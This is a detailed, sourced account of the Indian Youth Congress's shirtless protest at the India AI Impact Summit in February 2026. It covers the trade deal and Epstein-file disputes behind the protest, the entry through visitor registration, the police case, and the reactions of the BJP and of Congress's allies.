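# The Youth Congress protest at the India AI Impact Summit, February 2026

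## The summit, the parties and the disputes behind the protest

On 20 February 2026, about ten members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of India's main opposition party, held a short protest at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. They took off their outer clothes in an exhibition hall and shouted slogans against Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Police later built a conspiracy case against 18 people, and a dispute over bail reached the Delhi High Court.

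The slogans concerned a trade deal with the United States and the papers of the American sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which Indian politicians had been fighting over for about three weeks. Uday Bhanu Chib, the Youth Congress president, told The Federal that the protest was over the trade deal and unemployment, and dismissed the summit as a "PR event" (*Youth Congress chief defends protest at AI summit*, 2026).

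### The summit

The summit was the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI. Britain hosted the first, called the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the next in Seoul in 2024, and France hosted the third, renamed the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. The purpose of the meetings also changed. The Bletchley Park summit was mostly about the dangers of the most advanced systems, whereas the Delhi organisers built their programme around "People, Planet and Progress". Only one of their seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The others' topics included economic growth, access to computing resources, skills and science.

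India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology ran the summit at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. It scheduled the event for 16 to 20 February, then kept the exhibition open for an extra day. More than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries took part. Modi opened the exhibition on 16 February and the summit proper on 19 February, where French President Emmanuel Macron and UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke. More than 20 heads of state attended, along with the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

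India was the first country in the Global South to host one of these summits, and the government wanted it to be seen as a builder of AI as well as a market for it. During the week, the government launched a state-backed language model covering 22 Indian languages and announced more than 20,000 additional AI chips for a national pool of 38,000. It also set a Guinness World Record, for some 250,000 pledges of responsible AI use in 24 hours. The previous year had gone badly for Indian foreign policy, above all with Washington, so the presence of many foreign leaders was welcome. Himanshu Shukla, a spokesperson for Modi's party, defended the summit to The Federal by citing foreign approval as evidence of its success, including a tribute on the Burj Khalifa tower in Dubai and Macron's reported admiration for Indian AI.

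By 20 February the summit had also drawn ridicule. Galgotias University, a private institution, had exhibited a robotic dog that its representative described as the university's own work. Social media users recognised it as the Unitree Go2, a Chinese product sold for 200,000 to 300,000 rupees. The organisers told the university to leave its stall, and the university apologised, blaming an "ill-informed" representative. The incident also embarrassed the government because the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had shared a video of the robot, which he later deleted.

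Other complaints were about organisation. An entrepreneur from Bengaluru said wearable devices had vanished from their company's stall inside the security zone, though the police later recovered them. Delegates reported going without food or water during a security lockdown. On 19 February, the organisers shut out the public for Modi's visit, including people who had registered for that day. Priyank Kharge, a Congress minister in the state of Karnataka, afterwards called the summit "chaotic" and said it had focused on the prime minister rather than on innovators, according to The Tribune's *Leaders across parties condemn Youth Cong protest at AI Impact Summit*. Some technology-policy writers objected that company executives got a high-level platform beside heads of government, while labour and human rights groups got nothing comparable.

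### The parties

Modi's Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has led the national government since 2014. The Indian National Congress, usually called Congress, governed India for most of the decades after independence and is now the largest opposition party. Its best-known figure, Rahul Gandhi, leads the opposition in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. The Youth Congress belongs to Congress but has its own president, office-bearers and local committees. Chib has been its president since September 2024.

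Congress belongs to the INDIA bloc (Indian National Developmental Inclusive Alliance), a group of parties formed to oppose the BJP. One of its most important partners is Akhilesh Yadav's Samajwadi Party. That party's base is Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, where it won 37 of the 80 Lok Sabha seats in the 2024 general election while allied with Congress. After the bloc lost the Bihar state election heavily in November 2025, The Pioneer's *Bihar polls* (2025) described Congress as taking the blame and the alliance in Uttar Pradesh as in doubt. Yadav responded in December by promising that the alliance would hold, as reported in The Federal's *Akhilesh Yadav vows to keep INDIA bloc united, backs SP–Congress alliance* (2025). The two parties were still allies in February 2026, with a state election in Uttar Pradesh due the following year.

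Mayawati's Bahujan Samaj Party (BSP) belonged to neither camp. It draws its core support from Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste order, and has governed Uttar Pradesh four times. Its strength has since collapsed. The Wire counted one BSP member in the 403-seat state assembly and none elected to the Lok Sabha in 2024. On 18 February, two days before the protest, Mayawati called reports of a coming alliance "fake news", according to IANS's *Mayawati dismisses alliance buzz as ‘fake news’, says BSP will go solo*. She often attacked both the BJP and Congress, so a rebuke to the Youth Congress from her would damage Congress less than one from Yadav, who had reasons to keep quiet.

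### The trade deal

India and the United States began negotiating a broad trade agreement in February 2025. Relations then soured, and US tariffs on Indian goods rose to 50 per cent. President Donald Trump announced a deal at the start of February 2026, and on 6 February (7 February in India) the two governments published a framework for an "interim agreement", meant as a first step towards the broader one. Trump also issued an executive order that month scrapping half of the 50 per cent tariff, a punitive duty for India's purchases of Russian oil, as The News (2026) reported.

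The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) sets out the terms. India agreed to eliminate or reduce tariffs on all US industrial goods and a wide range of food and farm products, including tree nuts, fruit, soybean oil, wine and spirits, red sorghum for animal feed, and distillers' grains (a residue of making alcohol from grain, fed to livestock). The United States agreed to charge 18 per cent on Indian goods such as clothing, leather and chemicals, and to remove that tariff on generic medicines, gems and aircraft parts once the two sides had concluded the interim agreement. India also said it "intends to purchase" $500 billion of US energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years, and promised to deal with long-standing non-tariff barriers to American food.

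Farm groups objected at once, arguing that the competition would be unequal. Rakesh Tikait, a farmers' leader quoted in The Dairy Site's *Indian farm groups plan to fight India-US trade pact*, said that American farmers have larger holdings and higher subsidies, while Indian farmers lose crops to weak processing infrastructure and face rising costs. The Samyukt Kisan Morcha, a coalition of more than 100 farm groups, expected subsidised imports to lower domestic prices and therefore rural incomes. Krishna Prasad, another farm leader, singled out distillers' grains, sorghum and soybean oil in Business Today's *Farmers plan pan-India Protests over India-US trade deal on February 12*, and said that dairy farmers would suffer too. On 12 February thousands of farmers protested across the country, and some burned copies of the pact. Congress members of parliament stood outside the parliament complex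 the same day with placards reading "Trap Deal", according to The Express Tribune (2026).

Confusion over a White House fact sheet made the suspicion worse. The fact sheet, published on 9 February, added "certain pulses" (lentils, chickpeas and similar crops) to the list of farm goods, though the joint statement had not mentioned them. It also described India's intention to buy $500 billion of goods as a commitment. Bloomberg's *US Says Trade Deal With India to Include Concessions on Pulses* (2026) reported that the opposition cited the addition of pulses as a sign of poor transparency. The White House then revised the fact sheet to remove the disputed points, and on 12 February the Indian government insisted that the joint statement remained the basis of the deal, as Devdiscourse's *India-US joint statement remains basis for interim trade agreement* (2026) records.

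Commerce Minister Piyush Goyal defended the India–US interim trade pact, telling reporters, "We have not included any item where any Indian farmer will be hurt," according to Outlook Business' *India–US Interim Trade Pact Won’t Harm Farmers or MSMEs, Says Piyush Goyal*. He said that India had given no tariff relief on meat, poultry, dairy, soybean, maize, rice, wheat or sugar, and that no genetically modified items would enter the country.

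Both sides were partly right. The joint statement does not mention dairy, so Prasad's warning about it had no basis in the published terms, although the statement's list of products ends with unspecified "additional products". But Goyal's claim that the pact gave American farm products no import advantage is hard to reconcile with India's promise in the statement to lower tariffs on a wide range of them. The protection of soybean and maize was also narrower than it sounded. India kept its tariffs on the crops but agreed to cut them on soybean oil and on distillers' grains, which in the United States come mostly from maize. How much this would hurt Indian growers depends on quantities and tariff rates that are not in the joint statement.

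The agreement that the protesters denounced had still not taken effect by early December 2026. On 20 February, the day of the protest, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used to impose the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The ruling removed the legal basis for the 18 per cent rate, and negotiators had to start redrafting. IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) reported in November that the two sides had not yet signed. Later that month the US Trade Representative proposed a 25 per cent tariff on Indian imports, with a possible cap at 17 per cent, according to The New Indian Express' *India-US trade deal nearing completion, says Piyush Goyal* (2026). After another round of talks ended on 2 December, Goyal said in Times of Oman's *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress*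 (2026) that the countries should "cross the hump in the near future".

### The "Epstein Files" slogan

Jeffrey Epstein was a New York financier with many powerful acquaintances. He pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution, and died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex-trafficking charges. On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released more than three million pages of records from its investigations of Epstein. A name can appear in these records for many reasons, and most of the Indian names in them have no connection to his crimes.

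The slogan goes back mainly to one email. Epstein sent it in July 2017, just after Modi had become the first Indian prime minister to visit Israel. The recipient, identified in the records only as "Jabor Y.", was apparently from Qatar. Most of the message was advice on how Qatar should handle regional tensions. In its eighth point, Epstein wrote that Modi "took advice" and had "danced and sang in israel" to please the American president, and claimed in capital letters that this had worked. The Wire's *MEA Slams Epstein Email Claims After Congress Targets Modi* reported that Pawan Khera, a Congress spokesperson, called this a "matter of national shame" and demanded to know what Epstein had advised. Chib repeated the charge on the day of the protest.

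Epstein did not write whose advice Modi took. Congress inferred that it was Epstein's, which is a natural reading of a boastful email, but the email contains no supporting detail. Newsreel Asia's *The India Thread in the Epstein Files* (2026), an April review of the Indian references, found no public evidence of any direct engagement between Epstein and Modi. In its response on 31 January, the foreign ministry confirmed that Modi had made an official visit to Israel and dismissed the rest as "trashy ruminations by a convicted criminal".

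The evidence of contact between Epstein and people around Indian politics is stronger. Dasgupta (2026), in *Convicted sex offender Epstein's files show Anil Ambani was in touch*, reviewed the messages that Epstein exchanged with Anil Ambani, the chairman of the Reliance Group, between 2017 and 2019. In March 2017 Ambani wrote that "leadership" in Delhi wanted Epstein's help arranging meetings with Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner and strategist Steve Bannon. Whether Ambani had any authority from the government is unclear. In May 2019 Epstein told Bannon that Modi was "sending someone" to a meeting that Thursday, and Epstein's calendar listed only Ambani that day. Epstein then suggested to Ambani that Modi might enjoy meeting Bannon. Ambani replied "sure", which Epstein reported to Bannon as "modi on board". Because Epstein inflated that reply, he is an unreliable source on what Modi did in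 Israel.

Hardeep Singh Puri, now a BJP minister, also corresponded with Epstein from 2014. According to scheduling emails, he was at Epstein's Manhattan house at least three times. Puri has described the contact as professional. Newsreel Asia found nothing in the released material linking Puri's meetings to Epstein's crimes. It also found no criminal charge or court finding arising from Ambani's exchanges.

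Rahul Gandhi linked the Epstein papers to the trade deal. On 3 February he told reporters outside parliament that Modi was "compromised" and had sold out India's farmers under American pressure. Scroll's *PM Modi is ‘compromised’, buckled under pressure to sell out farmers’ blood* lists the two "pressure points" he named as the Epstein files and a US case against the Indian businessman Gautam Adani. The Youth Congress took its slogan "PM is compromised" from this argument. Gandhi's allegation is about motive, and the published documents do not establish it. Epstein died more than six years before the deal, so the emails cannot record how anyone negotiated it. Nobody has produced evidence that Modi gave way on trade because he feared what Washington might disclose or prosecute.

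### How a criminal case moves through the Indian courts

An Indian criminal case usually starts with a first information report (FIR), in which the police record an alleged offence and open an investigation. Two recent codes apply, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), which defines offences and penalties, and the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS), which sets out the procedure. The police must bring anyone they arrest before a magistrate within 24 hours. The magistrate can then order police custody for questioning, for at most 15 days in all, or judicial custody, which means jail. Bail is a right for offences classed as bailable. For other offences a court decides, considering factors such as the risk that the accused will flee or interfere with witnesses. When the police finish investigating, they file a chargesheet naming the accused, the alleged offences and the evidence. If they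 take longer than 60 or 90 days, depending on the gravity of the offence, an accused person still in custody can claim bail on that ground alone. The chargesheet presents only the police's case, and a judge must decide whether it justifies formal charges before there can be a trial. The accused is presumed innocent until convicted. Magistrates' courts are the lowest courts involved. Sessions courts, the next level up, try the gravest offences and review magistrates' orders, and the High Court supervises both. Either of the higher courts can grant bail that a magistrate has refused, or suspend bail that a magistrate has granted.

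## What happened in Hall 5 on 20 February

The protest began about an hour and a half after the exhibition reopened to the public. The organisers had kept ordinary visitors out on Thursday 19 February because of the leaders' plenary and VIP movements, and planned to readmit them at 11 am on Friday, as Panda reported in *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19* (2026). The Youth Congress members came in with the other visitors.

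### Getting past security

Delhi Police had prepared for protesters. Three days earlier, a senior officer described the arrangements to the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI), whose report The Patriot published as *Over 4,000 cameras, 15,000 personnel deployed for AI Impact Summit security* (2026). The officer said that "not even graffiti or posters should be able to disturb peace." Police had divided the area around Bharat Mandapam into ten zones, each under a senior officer, and the venue had more than 500 cameras. Surveillance teams had spent nearly a month watching "repeat protesters" and had loaded their photographs into a facial recognition system that would send an alert if one of them appeared at a sensitive place.

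The protesters got in by registering as general visitors, which anybody could do, according to Devesh Kumar Mahla, the additional commissioner of police for New Delhi, in ThePrint's *Youth Congress shirtless at AI summit* (2026). Visitors filled in a form on the summit website and received an entry QR code by email, tied to their name and their organisation or institution, a student from Ludhiana who was there that day explained in Rediff's *Youth Congress workers' shirtless protest disrupts AI Summit* (2026). The protesters wore sweaters and jackets over T-shirts printed with slogans, and the guards did not notice the T-shirts. The group had first thought of putting printed stickers on black umbrellas, but doubted that the umbrellas would get past security, according to police sources quoted in The Week's *How did Youth Congress workers access entry for the AI Impact Summit* (2026).

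At first the police seemed reluctant to explain any of this. When a reporter asked Anand Mishra, another senior officer, how the group had got in, Mishra said only that police were "taking action", according to IANS's *Delhi Police say taking legal action after Youth Cong members breach security*. Four days later, at a press conference covered by Editorji's *Shirtless protest at AI Summit*, a special commissioner called the protest a premeditated attempt to breach the security cordon. "Breach" is a strong word for what Mahla had described, which involved no forged pass or forced gate.

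The entry exposed a gap between what the police had promised and what the system could do. A QR code tied to a name helps police find out afterwards who was in the building, but it keeps nobody out unless somebody checks the names against a list. All four men arrested that day held posts in the Youth Congress, so checking their names might have revealed the connection. Either the facial recognition system's list did not include these men or its alerts failed to stop them. The protesters were carrying printed cotton, which a weapons search has no reason to catch, so their entry does not show that an armed attacker could have got in.

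### From the hall to the lobby

Mahla said the protest began at about 12.30 pm. One man set it off near Hall 5, an exhibition hall, by taking off his outer layer and waving a printed T-shirt, according to the police account in The Tribune's *Youth Cong protesters enter AI Summit venue using QR codes* (2026).

It is less clear whether the men started inside the hall or just outside it. According to ThePrint, Mahla said they undressed when they entered Hall 5, but The Statesman's *Youth Congress stages shirtless protest at AI Impact Summit, BJP hits back* quotes the same officer as saying "near Hall 5". People inside one of the halls said they heard a crowd shouting outside, went to look and found a group of shirtless men, according to NDTV's *Shirts Off, Youth Congress Workers Protest At AI Summit Over India-US Deal* (2026). Police later told a court that the group had assembled near the Google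 stall on an agreed signal, according to ThePrint's *‘Symbolic political critique’* (2026). The group kept moving during the few minutes the protest lasted, so these accounts may describe different moments.

Videos of the protest spread quickly. In one, the men chant "PM is compromised" and "the youth of the country is no longer silent". The Free Press Journal's *High-Voltage Drama At AI Impact Summit 2026!* (2026) reported two other slogans, "India's dignity is not up for negotiation" and "Inquilab Zindabad" ("long live the revolution"), a cry from the struggle against British rule. The men carried no party flags or symbols. Bystanders learned who the protesters were when one of the men said he was from the Youth Congress, according to Outlook India's *Indian Youth Congress Workers Protest Against PM Modi* (2026).

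A second video shows the group leaving the hall for the lobby, where they stood in front of a large summit backdrop and kept chanting. IANS reported that some of them took photographs there. Onmanorama (2026) places this scene after security staff had removed the men from the hall. A police officer said that the protesters "were removed immediately", but they were not yet under anyone's control in the lobby, since they had time to line up and take pictures. The removal was quick and seems to have happened in two stages.

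Most visitors were startled, and some were angry. One, wearing an entry badge, told the men in the lobby that they were the ones "who were compromised", said they had tarnished India's image and urged the guards to take them away. Another told IANS that people with a different opinion should "present it properly". Others argued heatedly with the protesters. None of the visitors quoted that day took the protesters' side, but reporters quoted only a few people from a very large crowd.

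Security staff then bundled the group out, and police took them to Tilak Marg police station. That evening police formally arrested four men: Krishna Hari and Kundan Yadav from Bihar, Ajay Kumar from Uttar Pradesh, and Narasimha Yadav from Telangana. News outlets disagree about the men's titles. ThePrint, for example, calls Hari a national coordinator, while The Federal calls him a national secretary. Police also registered an FIR that day, alleging criminal conspiracy, unlawful assembly and assault on public servants, among other offences.

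### What they wore and how many they were

The white T-shirts carried pictures of Modi and Donald Trump and the slogans "PM is compromised", "India-US Trade Deal" and "Epstein Files". A magistrate's order from the next day, quoted in Rediff's *'Blatant assault on public order'* (2026), gives the wording as "India US Trade Deal Compromised", which looks like two of these slogans run together.

Almost every headline called the protest "shirtless", but the reports differ on whether the men were bare-chested. Editorji and The Week wrote that the men took off their shirts to reveal the printed T-shirts, in which case nobody was bare-chested. ThePrint wrote that a few stood bare-chested and held the T-shirts up. The most useful evidence is a photograph that Congress supplied to the press. *'Shirtless' protest at AI summit sparks political storm in India* (Mateen and Dey) describes it as showing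 eleven men on a red carpet at the venue, at least seven of them shirtless and nine holding up T-shirts with the two leaders' faces. Since the men had come in with the T-shirts under their jackets, most of them must have taken off both layers. Others may have kept their T-shirts on, which would explain PTI's phrase "wearing or holding".

The photograph shows eleven men, close to the official count. On the day, officials generally spoke of about ten protesters, and a senior officer said that police had detained around ten. Nagaland Post's *Protest at AI Summit* quotes Mahla giving a higher figure of around 15 participants. It also reports that police were looking for seven more Youth Congress members besides the four under arrest. That makes eleven in total, though the match with the photograph may be a coincidence. Ten or eleven is the best-supported figure for the men who protested openly.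 Mahla's 15 could include people who came in with the men in the photograph but are not in it. The later total of 18 accused is not a count of protesters, because the police case also covers alleged planners.

It is unclear how many people police detained. Mahla told reporters, "We detained four of them and are identifying the rest," and prosecutors said in court the next day that police needed custody of the four to arrest others who had "fled". Neither statement fits with ten men being held at a police station. Guards may have removed about ten men from the building and police kept only four, or police may have released some before deciding to open a serious case. That evening, officers raided addresses across the Delhi region and reviewed more than 15 video clips to identify people they had encountered at lunchtime.

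### Interruption and injuries

The protest lasted a few minutes, and the summit then carried on as usual, according to NewsDrum (2026). The Free Press Journal wrote that the protesters briefly halted proceedings, but it did not name a session. The protesters were among exhibition stalls and then in a lobby, while sessions were under way elsewhere in the complex. They certainly interrupted the visitors around them, but there is no good evidence that they stopped a talk or a meeting. In an order granting bail to nine of the accused on 1 March, a magistrate found no evidence of damage to property or of panic among delegates, and described the protesters' exit as "orderly via escort", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *Youth Congress protest at AI Summit was political dissent*.

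That description is hard to reconcile with what the police had alleged from the first evening, when officials spoke of a "protracted scuffle" in which some officers suffered minor injuries. The details then shifted. In court on 21 February, the police said three officers had been injured, according to Scroll's *Youth Congress protest at AI summit inspired by Nepal’s Gen Z agitation* (2026). ThePrint's *Cops say Bharat Mandapam recced before AI Summit protest* (2026) reports that the police told the court of two, both assistant sub-inspectors or of similar rank. The magistrate's order that day referred to "grievous injuries" and cited medico-legal records, which Indian hospitals draw up when an injury may become a police matter.

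There is some documentation of injuries, but the word "grievous" is doubtful. In Indian criminal law it means an injury on the scale of a broken bone or lasting damage. According to ThePrint's list of its provisions, the FIR relied on section 121(1) of the BNS, which covers ordinary hurt to a public servant. Grievous hurt falls under the next subsection and carries up to ten years in prison, but according to the bail order, none of the alleged offences carried more than seven. The charge therefore fits the first description, of minor injuries.

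How the officers were hurt matters more for the accused. The prosecution said that the protesters assaulted police who tried to stop them, according to The Statesman's *‘Youth Congress chief was the mastermind behind AI Summit shirtless protest’* (2026). But the special commissioner told the press that officers were injured "during the process of restraining them", which could happen without anyone hitting them. Defence lawyers replied that no footage showed an attack on an officer, and that the men had not brought even a lathi, the long stick common at Indian street protests.

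The footage that did circulate suggests violence against the protesters, not by them. The Free Press Journal's *New Video Angle Shows Commoners Thrashing 'Shirtless' Youth Congress Workers* described a clip in which visitors confront the protesters and allegedly push and beat them. A melee like that could also have injured officers who stepped in. The venue had 500 cameras, so the police should have footage of any assault on their officers, which they could present at a trial. On the public evidence, a few officers probably had minor injuries, but it is unproven that any protester struck one.

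After the protesters had gone, police sent extra officers to the venue, watched access to parts of the complex more closely and planned a stronger presence inside the halls. NewsDrum reported that access rules became stricter for the remaining sessions but did not say what the new rules were.

### What the Youth Congress said

Chib issued a statement the same afternoon, which Lokmat Times' *Will no longer remain silent on compromised nation's identity* (2026) carried at length. He called the trade deal a betrayal of farmers and the public that would benefit only the United States, and described "PM is compromised" as the anger of millions of unemployed young people. None of the slogans on the T-shirts mentioned jobs, so visitors in Hall 5 probably would not have guessed that the protest was also about unemployment.

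Chib also explained the choice of venue in the statement. "If we protest on the streets, we are stopped," Chib said, adding that the authorities used the IT Rules, which govern online platforms, as a pretext to remove social media posts critical of the government. "So what recourse do we have?" A Youth Congress post also called the media the government's mouthpiece. This argument is overstated as a reason for going to the summit, though it may have some force as a general complaint about the room for dissent. Farmers and Congress members of parliament had both managed to protest in public against the same deal on 12 February. The summit offered a bigger audience that included foreign delegates. Police later alleged that the group chose its spot for that reason.

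Chib insisted that the protest was peaceful and lawful. To describe its spirit, he invoked two heroes of the independence movement, Mahatma Gandhi and Bhagat Singh, a revolutionary who made "Inquilab Zindabad" famous and whom the British hanged in 1931. Chib also told The Federal that the foreign guests were educated people who knew India was a democracy and would not think less of it for a protest.

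"We are not against the AI Summit," the Youth Congress said in its post, and Chib's statement made the same point. His dismissal of the summit as a "PR event" is in some tension with this, but the protesters' slogans and clothing are consistent with it. The organisation made no demands on AI policy, including regulation, data, surveillance and the effect of AI on employment, even though unemployment was one of its two main themes. It came closest in the caption to a 28-second video, where it wrote of truth hidden behind the summit's "glittering stage" and of corporate interests trumping national ones. Rahul Gandhi had been more pointed before the protest, complaining that the summit put Indian data "up for sale" and showcased Chinese products. The protesters in Hall 5 left this criticism off their T-shirts, which were about the trade deal and Epstein.

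## How the political parties responded

BJP leaders complained about where the protest took place and which foreigners saw it, and said very little about the trade deal or the Epstein papers. Several of Congress's allies made the same complaint in milder language.

### The BJP's case

Pradeep Bhandari, a BJP spokesperson, called the protest "anti-national" on the day it happened, ThePrint reported. The term is a common accusation of disloyalty in Indian politics and has no fixed legal meaning. Bhandari also said, without offering evidence, that Rahul Gandhi's family had instructed the workers to protest, and he demanded that the family apologise to the nation. Rohan Gupta, another BJP spokesperson, inferred the next day that the Congress leadership had ordered the protest, arguing that the youth wing could not have acted on its own.

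Senior ministers expanded on the charge that same Friday. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh called the protest an attempt to tarnish India's reputation and said Congress put political gain above the national interest whenever India advanced, according to IANS's *Rajnath Singh denounces ruckus during AI summit, says nation’s honour undermined*. Yogi Adityanath, the BJP chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, told the state assembly that the protesters wanted to "spread anarchy" in front of people from over 100 countries, and called for strict action against whoever was behind them. Anurag Thakur, a BJP member of parliament, asked whether Congress was "anti-Modi" or had "now become anti-India", as NDTV (2026) reported.

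The language grew harsher on 21 February. Sudhanshu Trivedi, another BJP spokesperson, said the protest "amounts to treason" and called the protesters "sepoys of Lashkar-e-Rahul", according to The Tribune's *Congress faces heat from several quarters over ‘shirtless’ protest at AI summit*. The nickname plays on Lashkar-e-Taiba, the Pakistan-based militant group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Kiren Rijiju, a cabinet minister, spoke of a "big sin" and a conspiracy to malign India. Naresh Mhaske, an MP from the Shiv Sena, a BJP ally, wanted a sedition case against Rahul Gandhi. The evening before, the police had alleged offences much less serious than treason.

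Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, called Congress "anti-youth", a direct answer to Chib's claim to speak for unemployed young people. Vaishnaw told reporters that many exhibitors had talked to him about the protest and that all of them had condemned it, according to Asianet Newsable. People who had paid for a stall plausibly resented the disturbance, but exhibitors who talked to the minister in charge of the event are a poor sample of exhibitors, let alone of young Indians.

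At a public meeting in Meerut, Uttar Pradesh, on 22 February, Modi accused Congress of turning a global event into a platform for its "dirty and naked politics", and asked why its members had needed to undress when the country already knew they were naked, as The Week's *‘Dirty, naked politics’* (2026) reported. He also compared the summit to a village wedding, where everybody helps the host family so that guests leave with a good impression of the village. He said that the summit was the nation's event, not the BJP's, and that no BJP leader was there at the time. LatestLY's *PM Narendra Modi Bashes Congress Over Shirtless Protest* (2026) quotes these passages at length.

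The claim that the summit belonged to the whole country has some merit, since a Congress politician, the Telangana chief minister A. Revanth Reddy, addressed it on the day of the protest. K. T. Rama Rao, whose party is Congress's rival in Telangana, said the Youth Congress had protested "precisely" while Reddy was speaking. But Modi had opened both the exhibition and the summit, and the organisers had shut the public out for his visit, so Congress could reasonably say that the government had used a national event to promote its leader.

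Modi returned to the subject on 27 February, when he said the protest had exposed the "intellectual bankruptcy" of Congress, according to TaxTMI's *Congress not just removed clothes at AI Summit* (2026). The next day, at a rally in Ajmer, he said the party had become the "Muslim League-Maoist Congress", according to Deccan Chronicle's *INC Has Become Muslim League-Maoist Cong, Tries to Defame Country*. The Muslim League led the campaign that ended in the partition of India in 1947, and Maoist rebels have fought the Indian state for decades. Modi said that Congress "sneaks in anywhere it can" to malign the country, much as Maoists lay ambushes.

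The protest was useful to the BJP. The Tribune's column *Congress scores another own goal* argued that it came at the best possible moment for the government, after a bad start to the parliamentary session, the trade deal and the robotic dog. The Federal had called it a lifeline for the party on the day it happened. By contrast, *Media can’t kill India’s colonial mindset if it bows before VIPs* (Sharma, 2026) observed that the outrage gave the protesters more impact than they had probably expected. Both can be true, because the BJP leaders' anger brought the slogan "PM is compromised" to far more people, but most of the argument that followed was about the protesters' shirts.

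### The counter-protests

The BJP's youth wing, the Bharatiya Janata Yuva Morcha, protested outside Rahul Gandhi's home in Delhi on 20 February, and police detained some of its members. On 21 February, BJP workers demonstrated in cities including Jammu, Jaipur, Patna, Bengaluru, Panchkula and Indore. The Statesman's *Congress’ shirtless protest at AI summit sparks nationwide BJP backlash* also lists Surat and describes the demonstrations as coordinated, which seems right given how quickly they appeared and how similar their demands were.

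The BJP's Delhi president, Virendra Sachdeva, led a march towards the Congress headquarters in the city. The marchers called Congress and Gandhi "traitors", and police stopped them at a barricade. Sachdeva said that Gandhi was "playing into the hands of foreign forces" and should apologise publicly, according to IANS's *Delhi BJP workers protest outside Congress office, demand Rahul's apology*. Gandhi was near Mumbai that day, on his way to court in a defamation case from 2014. BJP workers waved black flags, a customary sign of protest in India, at his car as it passed a toll plaza.

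BJP and Congress workers clashed at some of these demonstrations, in Indore and Puducherry, and police stepped in after reports of stone-throwing, according to The Tribune. It is unclear which side threw the stones. The Hitavada's *BJYM members protest against Congress* (2026) described a confrontation at Baldevbagh Chowk, where hundreds of BJP youth-wing members gathered. Some broke through police barricades towards a Congress office where Youth Congress workers were waiting. Officers from nearly ten police stations kept the two groups apart for about half an hour. A local Congress leader, Amrish Mishra, alleged that the BJP members had tried to attack Congress workers, but the police said only that they had stopped people from reaching the office.

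Free Press Journal's *MP News* reported that in Mandsaur, Madhya Pradesh, a Congress leader allegedly faced the BJP workers with a slipper in her hand, a gesture of contempt. Demonstrators in Panchkula burned an effigy of Gandhi, according to News Arena. The BJP's women's wing was still protesting on 23 February, when members gathered in a Jaipur bazaar and recited religious verses at a Hanuman temple, according to ThePrint's *BJP’s women’s wing hold protest against ‘shirtless’ protest by Youth Cong*.

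Breaking barricades and throwing stones are more serious than anything the public evidence shows the protesters doing in Hall 5, which weakens the BJP's complaint about disorder. The party can still consistently object to the venue, since its own workers were in the streets and not in front of summit delegates.

### Mayawati, Yadav and the other critics

Mayawati condemned the protest in a post on X on 21 February. She called it "highly objectionable and condemnable" that people had expressed their anger in a "semi-nude manner" at a summit that had drawn international attention. She said such conduct could harm India's image, and that protecting the country's dignity on a global platform should be a priority.

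Mayawati objected to both the protesters' undress and the setting, but her stated reason mainly concerned the setting. In the passages that newspapers quoted, she did not repeat the BJP's charge of treason, blame Rahul Gandhi or give a view on the trade deal. She had no alliance to protect, so she risked little by speaking.

Samajwadi Party leader Akhilesh Yadav criticised both the government and Congress when he spoke to reporters in Jhansi the same day. He said that "the whole nation knows that the BJP lies", but that Congress should not have done something that "brings shame to our country" in front of foreign delegates. In a video that circulated online, he added that political battles should remain internal. In IANS's *Should raise issues at right place and time* (2026), party spokesperson Fakhrul Hasan Chaand said the topic of the protest "was nice, but the venue was not".

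Yadav and Mayawati both objected to protesting in front of a foreign audience, but Yadav's party agreed with the protesters about the government, and he did not mention their clothing in his quoted remarks. He probably spoke up partly because Uttar Pradesh is due to hold a state election in 2027. Adityanath had already denounced the protest in the state assembly, and Yadav would not have wanted to spend the campaign defending it.

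Other members of the INDIA bloc took much the same position. Manoj Jha, an MP from the Rashtriya Janata Dal, a Bihar party, told reporters on 20 February that there was real anger over the trade deal and the Epstein files, but that protesting at such a summit was "not a good choice", Asianet Newsable reported. Arvind Sawant, an MP from Uddhav Thackeray's faction of the Shiv Sena, said that people had a right to protest but should be mindful of the place, according to Asianet Newsable. Sawant also attacked the government over Galgotias University.

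News Arena's *AI Summit protest widens rift between Congress, allies* (2026) reported similar criticism from Aaditya Thackeray of the same faction and from Babul Supriyo of the Trinamool Congress, then IT minister of West Bengal. Thackeray called the summit a professional platform unsuited to political demonstrations. The report also wrongly describes the Samajwadi Party and the Rashtriya Janata Dal as consistent supporters of the government, so its account warrants some caution.

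ThePrint's *Modi tears into Congress over AI summit protest* (2026) reported that Modi, speaking in Meerut, thanked "all the allies" of Congress for having the courage to criticise it. "All" was an exaggeration, because the critics quoted in these reports came from four parties, and the alliance had started in 2023 with 26. They also gave Modi less support than his thanks implied, since the allies who discussed the protesters' grievances mostly thought them justified.

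Jha, one of the first to criticise the venue, then partly changed his mind and became its clearest defender among Congress's allies. In a newspaper article written more than 48 hours after the protest, he called the usual anxiety about India's "international image" "overstated". The Tribune's columnist suspected "the compulsion of coalition politics", which is possible, but Jha also gave reasons. Sharma quotes him describing the choice of site as "a calculated act of political communication" and arguing that a country's reputation rests on strong institutions and openness rather than an absence of dissent.

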